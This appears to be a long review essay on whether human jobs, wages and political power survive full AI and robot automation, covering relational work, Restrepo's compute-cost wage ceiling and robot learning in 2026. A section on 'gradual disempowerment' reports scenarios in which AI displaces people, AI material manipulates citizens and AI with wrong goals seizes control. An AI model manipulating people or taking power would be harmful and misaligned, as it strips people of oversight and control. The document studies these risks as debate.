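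The last tasks may also take a long time to automate, however hard companies try. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, modelled an economy in which machines learn new tasks from data. Even where machines eventually take over everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly, without suddenly dropping to zero. But wages stagnate in the long run while output explodes, so people could go on doing the last few tasks for a very long time without sharing much in the growth.

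## The case that people will pay for work done by people

Robots that could do every physical task would end the jobs that exist only because machines are clumsy. Other jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. For decades, computers have played better chess than any human, yet far more people follow Magnus Carlsen's games than games between two programs.

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas bases a forecast on this preference. He supposes that machines can produce anything people can, which he calls "a big if". Machine-made goods would then become very cheap, so everyone's money would go further. Few people want a fifth dishwasher, so more spending would go to things that are still scarce, including other people's time and attention. Jobs would shift with that spending into what Imas calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services that people value partly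 because a human provides them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

Imas's first example is Starbucks. Machines have been able to make good coffee for years, and the company tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff. It later decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. The chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. Only the notes need a person, so the example may mainly show that people go to cafés for a place to sit.

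### Why richer people might buy more human work

The argument depends on income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. Food has an elasticity below 1 because people can eat only so much, so it takes a smaller share of the budget as they get richer. Imas thinks that the elasticity of relational goods is well above 1. If income multiplies by g and the elasticity is ε, the share of income that goes to the product multiplies by

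$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

Suppose a household spends 10% of its income on human services. If the elasticity is 1.5, that share rises to 14% when income doubles and to 32% when income grows tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls to 7% and 3% for the same increases in income. An elasticity of 1.5 could not last forever, because the share would reach 100% once income had grown a hundredfold.

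Imas gives two kinds of evidence that rising incomes push spending in this direction. He cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects explain over 75% of the historical shift of economies from farming to manufacturing and then to services, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. He also compares households in a 2022 US survey. The highest-earning fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-earning fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

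Neither finding shows that the customers wanted a human. People who ate in restaurants in 2022 could not choose between a human waiter and an equally good robot, and nobody who paid for a degree could have bought the same one from a machine. They may have wanted only the meal or the degree, and tolerated the people who provided it.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poorer countries, many of which make standardised goods for rich ones. Customers in rich countries might start buying from automated factories at home before incomes in poorer countries have risen enough to support a large relational sector there.

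### What the experiments found

Imas uses an idea from the French theorist René Girard to explain why relational goods should have such a high elasticity. Girard thought that people want things largely because other people want them. Unlike someone who wants food, someone who wants what others lack can keep spending, because there is always someone else to outdo.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people would pay more for a T-shirt when others could not buy it. They brought 118 people into a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight, and asked each person for the most they would pay for a shirt made for the experiment. A random draw then set the price, and everyone who had offered at least that much bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by lying. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to select one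 to three people who could not buy a shirt. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people could not, and the average offer was nearly 50% higher.

The effect also appeared in auctions with 274 people. When the experimenter randomly barred two members of a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than people in groups of six with nobody barred, although they had fewer rivals. In an online study of 100 people, the median offer for an art print rose 50%, from $4 to $6, if 40 of them would be unable to buy it, though Imas's essay describes the rise as nearly a doubling.

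Another online study, with 446 people, is better evidence about the motive. Participants offered more for the print as the number of people who might miss out increased, but only if those people might want it more than they did. When Imas and Madarász told participants that the others wanted it less, the number who might miss out made no significant difference to their offers. Among participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, 51% offered more as that number increased, 29% did not change their offer and 20% offered less.

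None of these experiments compared a person's work with a machine's. A company could satisfy the desire for exclusive goods by making only a hundred copies by machine. Imas and Madarász mention the brand Supreme, which sells fairly ordinary clothes in limited quantities and was worth $2.1 billion in 2020. Exclusivity creates jobs only if buyers think machine-made goods cannot really be exclusive.

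Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI had contributed to each one. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI prints because anything made by AI seems endlessly reproducible, however few copies exist.

This experiment is the most relevant but is reported in the least detail, with no sample size or margin of error. In 2026 Imas described a similar comparison, between one copy and 500, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that scarcity made no difference to the price of the AI print, which does not match the 21%. Even the lower premium shows that AI art can be somewhat exclusive. In November 2024 a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million at auction,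 according to Columbia Business School. The buyer may have been paying for an early example of robot art, in which case later examples would be worth less.

The experiments with art prints are also weak evidence about nursing. Patients do not usually value a nurse more because other patients have none. For care, teaching and therapy, Imas relies instead on people's wish for empathy and company, which these experiments did not measure.

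### Whether computing power can replace the human touch

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that enough computing power could make up for any advantage people have. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also doubts that parents would refuse a superb AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. But he does not predict that machines will take every job of this kind, because such systems might need so much computing power that people would remain cheaper.

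In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give athletes as a counterexample. Motorbikes have long been faster than runners, but spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so more computing power does not bring a machine any closer to replacing a runner.

Restrepo is most convincing when the customer wants a result. Parents take a sick child to the doctor so that the child gets better, and most would choose whichever doctor, human or AI, cured more children. He is least convincing about sport, because spectators pay to watch people compete. Therapy is somewhere in between. Some patients want to feel less anxious and don't mind how it happens, while others want another person to understand them and might feel cheated by a perfect imitation.

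Thompson and colleagues add that athletes may not affect Restrepo's main conclusion, because an economy could keep growing without automating sport. Restrepo similarly calls work supplementary if people value it but growth does not depend on it. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and expects people to keep doing some of this work. Both sides therefore think people could still have jobs in a fully automated economy, but they disagree about whether a machine could compete for all of those jobs. That also affects pay, because Restrepo's upper limit on wages is the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker.

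### Preference, law and trust

A person may keep a job that a machine could do because customers prefer a person, because the law requires one, or because people do not yet trust the machine. The reason affects what would happen if a machine proved to be better at the work. Sports fans would still want to watch people. A court would have to keep its human judge until legislators changed the law. People who had used a human financial adviser only because they did not trust software would gradually switch.

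| What protects the job | Jobs that exist now | Jobs it might create | What could end the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers prefer a person | Athletes, performers, some carers and teachers | Experience designers, community curators | Tastes change, or buyers find other things to spend money on |
| The law requires a person, or someone to hold responsible | Judges, elected officials, licensed professionals | People who answer in court for an AI system's decisions | Legislators change the rules |
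| People do not trust machines | Financial advisers, nannies, doctors who explain a diagnosis | Certifiers who confirm that a human made something | Machines build up a better record |

Imas's list of future jobs includes designers, curators and certifiers. About six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940, so a list of future jobs made then would have missed most of them, and Imas's list may seem short for the same reason. The certifiers also show that one protection for human jobs can depend on another. Buyers who will pay extra for a handmade chair need to know that it is handmade. Once robots can copy the small mistakes a person makes, only a trusted record can prove that, and a machine might end up keeping the record.

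Many jobs are protected from automation in more than one way. Imas told Patel that people who hire a lawyer are paying partly for someone who will stand behind the advice and partly because of licensing rules, neither of which depends on a preference for human lawyers. A nanny's job may have all three protections, since parents might want their child to grow up around people, distrust a robot near the stairs, and live somewhere that requires a responsible adult in the house.

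Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who took part in the same conversation, considers the legal protections "transitional". People have lived under many political systems, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and he expects AI-run systems to outcompete the others if they turn out to be much more efficient. That could take a long time, because legislators decide whether legislators must be human and have an interest in keeping that requirement. But judges and legislators make up a tiny part of the workforce, so even permanent protection for them would protect few jobs. Licensing covers many more people, but governments can relax it one profession at a time.

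Trust may be the weakest protection, because it depends on what people believe about quality. Trammell also argues that when machines do nine-tenths of a job to a very high standard, the person doing the last tenth may spoil it. This reverses Gans and Goldfarb's argument that a firm may refuse to automate part of a job if the machine's poor work would spoil the rest. For example, a hospital that kept a human doctor to reassure its patients might eventually have to justify letting that doctor overrule a more accurate machine.

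### New things to buy

Trammell's main objection concerns preferences, the protection that Imas relies on most. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls products "human-intrinsic" if the human is part of what people want. He agrees that because of such products, the owners of robots might not collect nearly all income, even if robots can do everything and outnumber people. But he thinks they will probably stay a very small part of the economy.

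He asked Imas to think about Mongolians several centuries ago, who had horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. They might have predicted that once machines made everything except singers cheap, people would eventually spend nearly all their money on singers, because nobody can use unlimited yogurt or yurts. Instead, people invented a huge number of other things to buy, and the share of spending on singers has stayed negligible.

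In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell applied this to the evidence from rich households. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, but they still spend almost nothing on performers. Rich people's spending today shows what others would buy if they had more money and the same goods and services to choose from, but AI will also change which goods and services are available. Trammell does not think anyone could predict how a modern American with $40,000 a year spends money by studying a medieval lord.

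Imas replied to Patel that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. He was thinking of jobs like a doctor's once AI handles the insurance forms, the calls to drug companies and the diagnosis, while a person still explains the result and comforts the patient. The job is relational if patients will pay more for a person to do this. He also thinks the long decline of craftsmen is weaker evidence against demand for human work than it seems, because most families used to be too poor to turn down a cheap factory-made shirt.

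The broader category supports Imas's argument, since health care and education have become much larger parts of rich economies while singers have not. But the growth of health care does not settle the question either. For most of that time, patients could only get treatment from people, so we cannot tell from the spending whether they preferred human doctors or simply wanted to get well. Imas told Patel that the data needed to settle the question does not exist. He wants researchers to ask customers what they would pay for a service performed entirely by machines, and how much more they would pay if a person did one part of it.

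The preference might also fade as people get used to AI. Imas thinks evolution may protect it, because someone who prefers human company is more likely to find a partner and have children. That could matter over many generations, but it would be too slow to help a therapist who lost clients in the 2030s. Trammell described a much faster kind of selection. Some rich people never tire of what machines can make or do, such as exploring space, so they have more reason to save and invest. If they save more than people who spend on human services, they will eventually own most of the wealth, and their tastes will determine what the economy produces.

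### Whether it could employ most adults

Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, a little under a third of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. This figure overestimates current relational work because it counts whole sectors, including hospital billing clerks and dishwashers whom customers never see. Employment in these sectors would have to more than triple to include everyone who now has a job.

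The extra people would have plenty to do. Cutting school classes from 24 children to eight would require three times as many teachers, and most care homes could use far more staff. But a service can still be provided by people and need fewer of them, as Imas's example of the doctor shows. If AI did most of the job, some doctors would be out of work unless patients wanted many more consultations.

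Art could employ even fewer people, because it rewards fame. Imas points out in *Someday we will all be artists* that fans have paid $6,500 to hear Taylor Swift perform songs they could play at home for almost nothing. Nobody would pay that to hear the ten-thousandth-best singer. A reader replied that AI would lead more people to make art but fewer to gain lasting recognition as artists. A taste for exclusive things makes this worse, because handmade bowls would no longer be exclusive if everybody sold them.

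Human work also needs customers who can pay for it. Patel pointed out that baristas and ballerinas would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, while the machines would never buy a coffee or a ticket. If machines needed no human labour, all wages would have to come from what people chose to spend on human work. If that was 10% of income, wages would fall from about 60% of national income to 10%. But if the economy had also grown tenfold, total wages would still be about two-thirds higher than today, so a small share could support a lot of jobs.

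How many people had paid work would depend on who received the income from the machines. If ownership of the machines were widespread, or governments shared out the proceeds, people could use their dividends to hire one another as tutors, trainers and cooks. If the richest 1% of American adults received all the income, each of them would have to employ about 60 people to keep the present workforce in jobs. Some billionaires already employ that many, but it is hard to believe that nearly three million households would want to. So most adults could still have paid work in a fully automated economy, but only if they or people like them could afford to hire others.

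### A human plumber

Imas told Patel that his forecast holds only if people are not like horses. Travellers replaced horses with cars because they wanted to get somewhere, and the trip was worth just as much without the horse. Workers have some protection from being replaced if replacing them makes the product less valuable.

By that test, plumbers are mostly in the same position as horses. A customer with a leaking pipe wants the leak fixed and would be equally happy if a robot fixed it. Some might even pay extra to avoid having a stranger in the bathroom. In Imas's account, art flourished after the invention of photography, but many portrait painters lost their livelihoods because their customers had wanted a likeness and a camera could provide one for less.

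Some plumbing customers would still want a person. The owner of a historic house might want a craftsman to restore its original pipes by hand, much as collectors want handmade furniture. Others would like a human to explain whether the whole bathroom needs replacing, and someone who lives alone might enjoy the visit. But a company could send one salesperson to a hundred houses to explain the work and then send robots to do it, which would employ one person instead of a hundred plumbers.

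Law and trust would protect plumbers' jobs more than customers' preference for human workers would. Many places require a licence for plumbing work, and householders would want someone to hold responsible if a robot flooded the flat below. Those protections could last for years after the first capable robot appeared, but governments could license the robots and insurers could cover the damage. Being human would then help a plumber much less than it would help a nurse or a football coach.

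## The case that remaining jobs would not protect wages or political power

Nurses and football coaches could keep their jobs in a fully automated economy and still receive almost none of its income. Restrepo reaches this conclusion with a model in which machines can do any work at some cost, but people may keep working indefinitely. If he is right, jobs that survive automation could pay enough to live on while giving workers little of the gains from economic growth. These jobs might also give workers little influence over their governments.

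### The cost of replacing a worker

In the model, people or computers can do any kind of work. The amount of a particular kind that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one worker. Replacing someone who answers routine complaints might take very little computing power, while replacing a gifted therapist might take a huge amount.

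Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that total computing power grows without limit. This definition is broader than usual because it includes physical work. He assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and he counts the energy they use as part of Q. If only a very costly robot could replace a plumber, plumbing would have a high α. The model therefore describes what happens to pay once robots are good enough, and doesn't help predict when that will be.

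He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow forever without either doing ever more of it or valuing each extra unit ever more highly. His examples include producing energy, sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He calls all other work supplementary. By this definition, maintaining the pipes in a power station is a bottleneck, most household plumbing probably is too, and restoring antique taps by hand is supplementary.

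### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep machines out

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and most of it overall. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it is relatively best at, even if one is better at everything. By that principle, people should always have something to trade with AI, but a small example shows where this reasoning fails.

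In a hypothetical economy of 100 people that needs equal amounts of accounting and plumbing, each person can do one unit of either per day. Computers need one unit of computing power to do a unit of accounting and ten to do a unit of plumbing. Without computers, half the people do each job, and the economy produces 50 units of each a day. With 100 units of computing power, computers do all the accounting and everyone becomes a plumber, as comparative advantage predicts, and output doubles to 100 units of each.

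But computing power keeps growing. More accounting would be useless by itself, because 100 people cannot do any more plumbing. The owners of the computers therefore put some of them to work on plumbing, even though they are much worse at it than at accounting. From then on, every 11 extra units of computing power add one unit of output, with ten going to plumbing and one to accounting. Total output is

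$$Y = \frac{Q + 1{,}000}{11}$$

where Q is now the total amount of computing power, and 1,000 is the amount it would take to replace all 100 plumbers.

| Computing power | Daily output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 0.91 | 0.1% |

Economists' models usually multiply the contributions of labour and machines, so output would collapse without either, but here the contributions end up being added. If all 100 people stopped working when the economy had a million units of computing power, output would fall by only 0.1%. Restrepo shows that production eventually becomes a sum however tasks were combined at the start, provided that doubling every input doubles output. Any supplementary work that isn't automated adds one more term to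 the sum.

The people in the example never leave plumbing, so comparative advantage still determines which job they do, but it doesn't keep machines out of that job. Restrepo points out that only one country has to specialise in the original two-country example by the economist David Ricardo. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be in the position of a very large country.

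### Why pay has a ceiling

A plumber in the example saves ten units of computing power a day. Each of those units could produce 1/11 of a unit of output elsewhere, so the plumber earns 10/11 of a unit of output a day, or about 0.91. Nobody would pay more, because a machine would be cheaper. But pay doesn't fall to zero, because computing power remains scarce and has other uses.

People in jobs that have not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate the work. In Restrepo's account, these jobs remain because so many people are available to do them that pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

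The plumbers are still better off than they were without computers, when each person earned 0.5. Restrepo argues that this generally holds for workers as a group, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, their total pay should therefore not be lower than before.

Workers may still be worse off than in a half-automated economy, though. Suppose computing power were plentiful but machines could not do plumbing. Output would be stuck at 100, and the plumbers would receive all of it, or 1 each, because only plumbing would be scarce. Jones and Tonetti's model gives this result when a few essential tasks always need people. Once machines could do plumbing, pay would drop to 0.91 if a unit of plumbing took ten units of computing power, or to 0.5 if it took one.

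Thompson and colleagues make a similar criticism. They accept that workers may gain from going from no automation to full automation, but think it unclear whether workers would gain if the starting point were today's partial automation. They cite research finding that wages have fallen when machines mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

Some tradespeople may already be earning a temporary premium of this kind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reported that construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. In Restrepo's model, such a premium disappears suddenly if an invention was all that automation still needed. If the invention already exists but there isn't enough computing power to use it everywhere, pay changes gradually. A breakthrough in robot hands could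 therefore lower plumbers' pay much more abruptly than a slow fall in the price of robots that already worked.

### How small labour's share could get

The same reasoning puts a limit on the labour share. If C is the computing power it would take to replace everyone, then

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{C}{Q + C}$$

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the low end, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵. If total computing power reached 10²⁸ operations per second, labour's share would be at most 8 × 10²⁵ / (10²⁸ + 8 × 10²⁵), or about 0.8%. At the high end, the limit would be about 44%. The result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well, but even with the higher estimate, another hundredfold increase in computing power would lower the limit to about 0.8%.

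The limit has no effect yet. Restrepo puts the world's current computing power at 10²¹, or 1/80,000 of the lower figure for all human brains. But computing power is growing fast. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), uses estimates that imply a total of about 10²² for Nvidia's chips alone in early 2026, doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the total would match the lower figure for all human brains in about 2036 and reach 10²⁸ in about 2042.

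Those dates rely on chip production never slowing down, even though it requires a lot of mining and construction. Counting a brain's operations is also a poor way to measure what it would take to replace a plumber, because the replacement would need hands too.

If the economy were 75 times as large, even 0.8% of income would match today's total wages. Wages could also keep rising. Restrepo's basic model holds technology fixed, but he also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. In that economy, computing power becomes more productive over time, and so does human work worth a given amount of computing power.

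Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that research effort has to grow by about 3% to improve technology by 1%. Using that estimate, Restrepo's equations imply that if computing power grew by 30% a year, wages would rise by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. Workers' pay would double every seven years, but their share of income would shrink towards zero.

### New jobs and bargaining power

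Suppose people invent a job, such as organising street festivals, that machines could do but aren't used for. It could employ millions of people, but if they all went on strike, the economy would keep growing without festivals. They also could not demand much higher pay, because machines would replace them above a certain wage.

Workers have much more bargaining power if growth depends on their job. If machines could never do the job, Restrepo's definition of AGI would not apply, and the workers could claim a large part of future growth, like the plumbers who earned 1 each. If machines could do the job but were still too expensive, the workers could demand higher wages only up to the point where buying the machines became worthwhile. The bargaining power of workers in any job proposed as the future of human work therefore depends partly on what would happen to everyone else if they stopped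 doing it.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that new jobs can escape automation for long. Technology has created new kinds of work, such as web development, while destroying others. But people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. The exception is the relational sector, where customers want a human, so the price of a machine would not limit pay.

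### When pay rises and when it falls

Trammell and Korinek compared many economic models of full automation. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly all of them, but total pay may rise or fall.

In one argument, humanoid robots are like immigrants. If the robots have exactly the same skills as the existing population, pay is unchanged once investors have provided enough buildings and equipment for the larger workforce. If the robots' skills differ a little, the things people do relatively well become more valuable as the robots multiply, and total wages rise quickly. Plumbers could still lose out if the robots were unusually good at plumbing and plumbers couldn't change jobs.

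Pay can fall when robots and workers compete for the same investment. An investor can buy a van for a plumber or put the money towards a robot. As robots improve, more of the money goes to them, and the plumber has to work with less equipment. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, if equipment receives a third of the income in businesses that employ people, wages rise only when workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

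Robots also compete with people for land and minerals. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and only the robots improve, wages fall towards zero. But natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income. At that share, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages would still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people were above about 20, which would make robots very close to perfect substitutes for workers in general.

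Trammell and Korinek also consider a case in which robots learn to build more robots but remain bad at producing what consumers want. The robots might, for example, run the factories in Binder's robot economy but be unable to repair old bathrooms. Labour would then probably keep a significant share of income. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to last, because rising wages eventually make even expensive machines profitable. A robot plumber that costs far too much today could be worth buying once human plumbers earned ten times as much.

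### Scarce materials and slow savings

Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo's model economy needs only labour and computing power, whereas a real one also needs resources such as rare earth minerals, which no amount of work can create. Trammell and Korinek think shortages of such resources are unlikely to stop growth soon. Rare earths are common in low concentrations, and sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses.

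But even a mild shortage would weaken Restrepo's reassurance about wages. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid machines for land and energy. He accepts that his argument fails in that case, but he adds that AI should also increase the supply of both.

The other objection is that computers may be able to do a job long before it is cheaper to use them than to employ people. Thompson and colleagues show that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would still make financial sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

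That analysis covered only vision systems, and cheaper chips are not the main way AI gets cheaper. According to Thompson and colleagues' own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient chips contributed only a 45-fold gain. So their objection looks weak for office work. It is stronger for plumbing, because better algorithms do not make a robot's motors cheaper.

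### When governments no longer need workers

Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive even the pay that Restrepo's model predicts. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, but the owners of AI might become rich enough to dominate politics and change the distribution of income.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) describe a broader danger they call gradual disempowerment, which does not require any AI system to seize power or even want it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how they think it could happen. AI replaces people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers. AI-generated material floods the culture and may manipulate people. The state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, and citizens have no way to take part in it. Each change makes the others harder to resist.

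The argument depends on why institutions serve people now. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in a podcast interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Liberal democracy appeared around the same time as the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks competition between countries explains why. In his account, countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. The timing is only weak evidence for this explanation, because so much else changed in those centuries.

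Binder makes the same argument by comparing automated states with states funded by oil. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people and often do, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing AI use, draws the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It recommends passing the tax early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

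Neither source gives much evidence for the comparison, and oil states differ a lot. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered a major oilfield in 1969, and it still is one. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens without letting them choose their rulers. Norway's experience suggests that institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they were strong before it arrived, which is a reason to pass laws early. But the comparison may understate the danger, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, police officers and nurses, and a fully automated state would not.

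Slow progress in robotics would delay this kind of disempowerment more than it would delay an AI that took control while people worked for it. A government whose officials were all AI systems would still depend on human soldiers, electricians and plumbers, who could refuse to work. But former office workers would already have lost the power to do that, and the people who still had it might not use it on their behalf.

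### Votes, laws and savings

People do not need a job to vote, own property or go to court. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. The comparison has limits, because pensioners are a minority that most workers expect to join, and no country has yet had a population in which almost nobody does paid work.

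Tom Davidson develops this reply in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax most of that money and give it to people. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. He accepts that his argument depends on AI systems doing what people intend.

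Davidson therefore thinks power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with no one. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it would be little comfort to most workers. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, says 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. If their work became almost worthless, they would depend on other people's willingness to share.

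In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answered Davidson that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more than they do now. Someone replying on his behalf added that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but may starve if they can no longer earn a wage. Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep it in practice. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it.

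A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. If the comparison holds, people would notice they were losing control and fight to keep it.

Jedlička similarly criticises Kulveit and co-authors for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to organise, and thinks conflict could begin before the most advanced AI exists, just because people expect it to arrive. He doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and a panic about AI could also do a lot of damage.

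Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Workers could push hardest for either policy while AI companies still needed huge numbers of them to build power stations and wire data centres. Slow progress in robotics would give them more years in which a strike could still stop growth. Once robots could do this work, people would have to rely on their votes and any concessions they had already won.

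## What robots can and cannot do in 2026

By late 2026 robots could not yet replace the people who build power stations and wire data centres. They could fold shirts, peel vegetables and sort car parts, but they did noticeably worse at tasks they had not practised. Companies were still working out how to make money from robots.

### Learning by imitation

Most of the new robots learn by copying people. An operator controls the robot remotely, for example by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. The operator usually repeats a task of 10–30 seconds hundreds of times, according to the roboticist Benjie Holson in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images.

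*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence built on top of a small general-purpose model. The general-purpose model had already learned from text and images, so it could recognise a teapot before it controlled an arm. A smaller network attached to it works out the movements, about a second at a time.

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings from many kinds of robot, on videos of people, and on earlier models' attempts, including failures. Copying failures would normally make a robot worse, so staff labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. During a task, the robot's instructions specify a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, the model kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings with labels, but without labels, more data could make it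 worse.

After learning a task by imitation, the robot practices it. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and further training makes the movements that worked more likely. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that on some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work a robot got through and roughly halved its failure rate.

All of this needs recordings of physical work, which are much scarcer than text. Language models learned from what people had already written for other reasons. But as Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out, nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody could put it into words. To test how much earlier robot training matters, the company gave a standard image-and-language model without that training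 the same demonstrations as its own robot model. The standard model failed at every task and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model.

One way around the shortage is to film people. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. That is far more than anyone could record by operating robots, but video does not record how hard a hand is pressing, which is the weakness Brooks describes.

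### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar kitchens

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training. It succeeds 60–80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them. They also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying things away and wiping up spills. It followed many more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did.

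In their most informative experiment, π0.7 used a pair of heavy industrial arms to fold a T-shirt, although all its recordings of folding came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as the people who taught it. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who also had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The arms had simple two-fingered grippers, and the operators might have improved with practice, so the result does not show the best that the AI or the arms could do on this task.

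Longer jobs are harder for robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when staff told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job that takes up to five minutes, it made several false starts and did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person.

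This supports Binder's argument that a clever AI could direct a less clever one that controls the arms. GPT-6 Astra can work out what to do but often fails to grip things, while π0.7 grips well but loses track of what to do in a long job. But the tasks were loading an air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel, which need little strength or precision. The researchers also found two old recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the task was not completely new. They say there is so much training data that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the model.

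Google DeepMind released a newer model in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable of its kind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for three of the more than 200 tasks in the company's tests. Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The robot also worked 20–30% faster. These are large improvements for one generation of models, but the newer model still failed at sweeping almost half the time.

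DeepMind's previous version, released in July, could already control a whole humanoid, including its legs. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. The newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) reports that Figure, a maker of humanoids, has released videos of its Helix 02 system using its hands and whole body. A video of a good attempt doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed.

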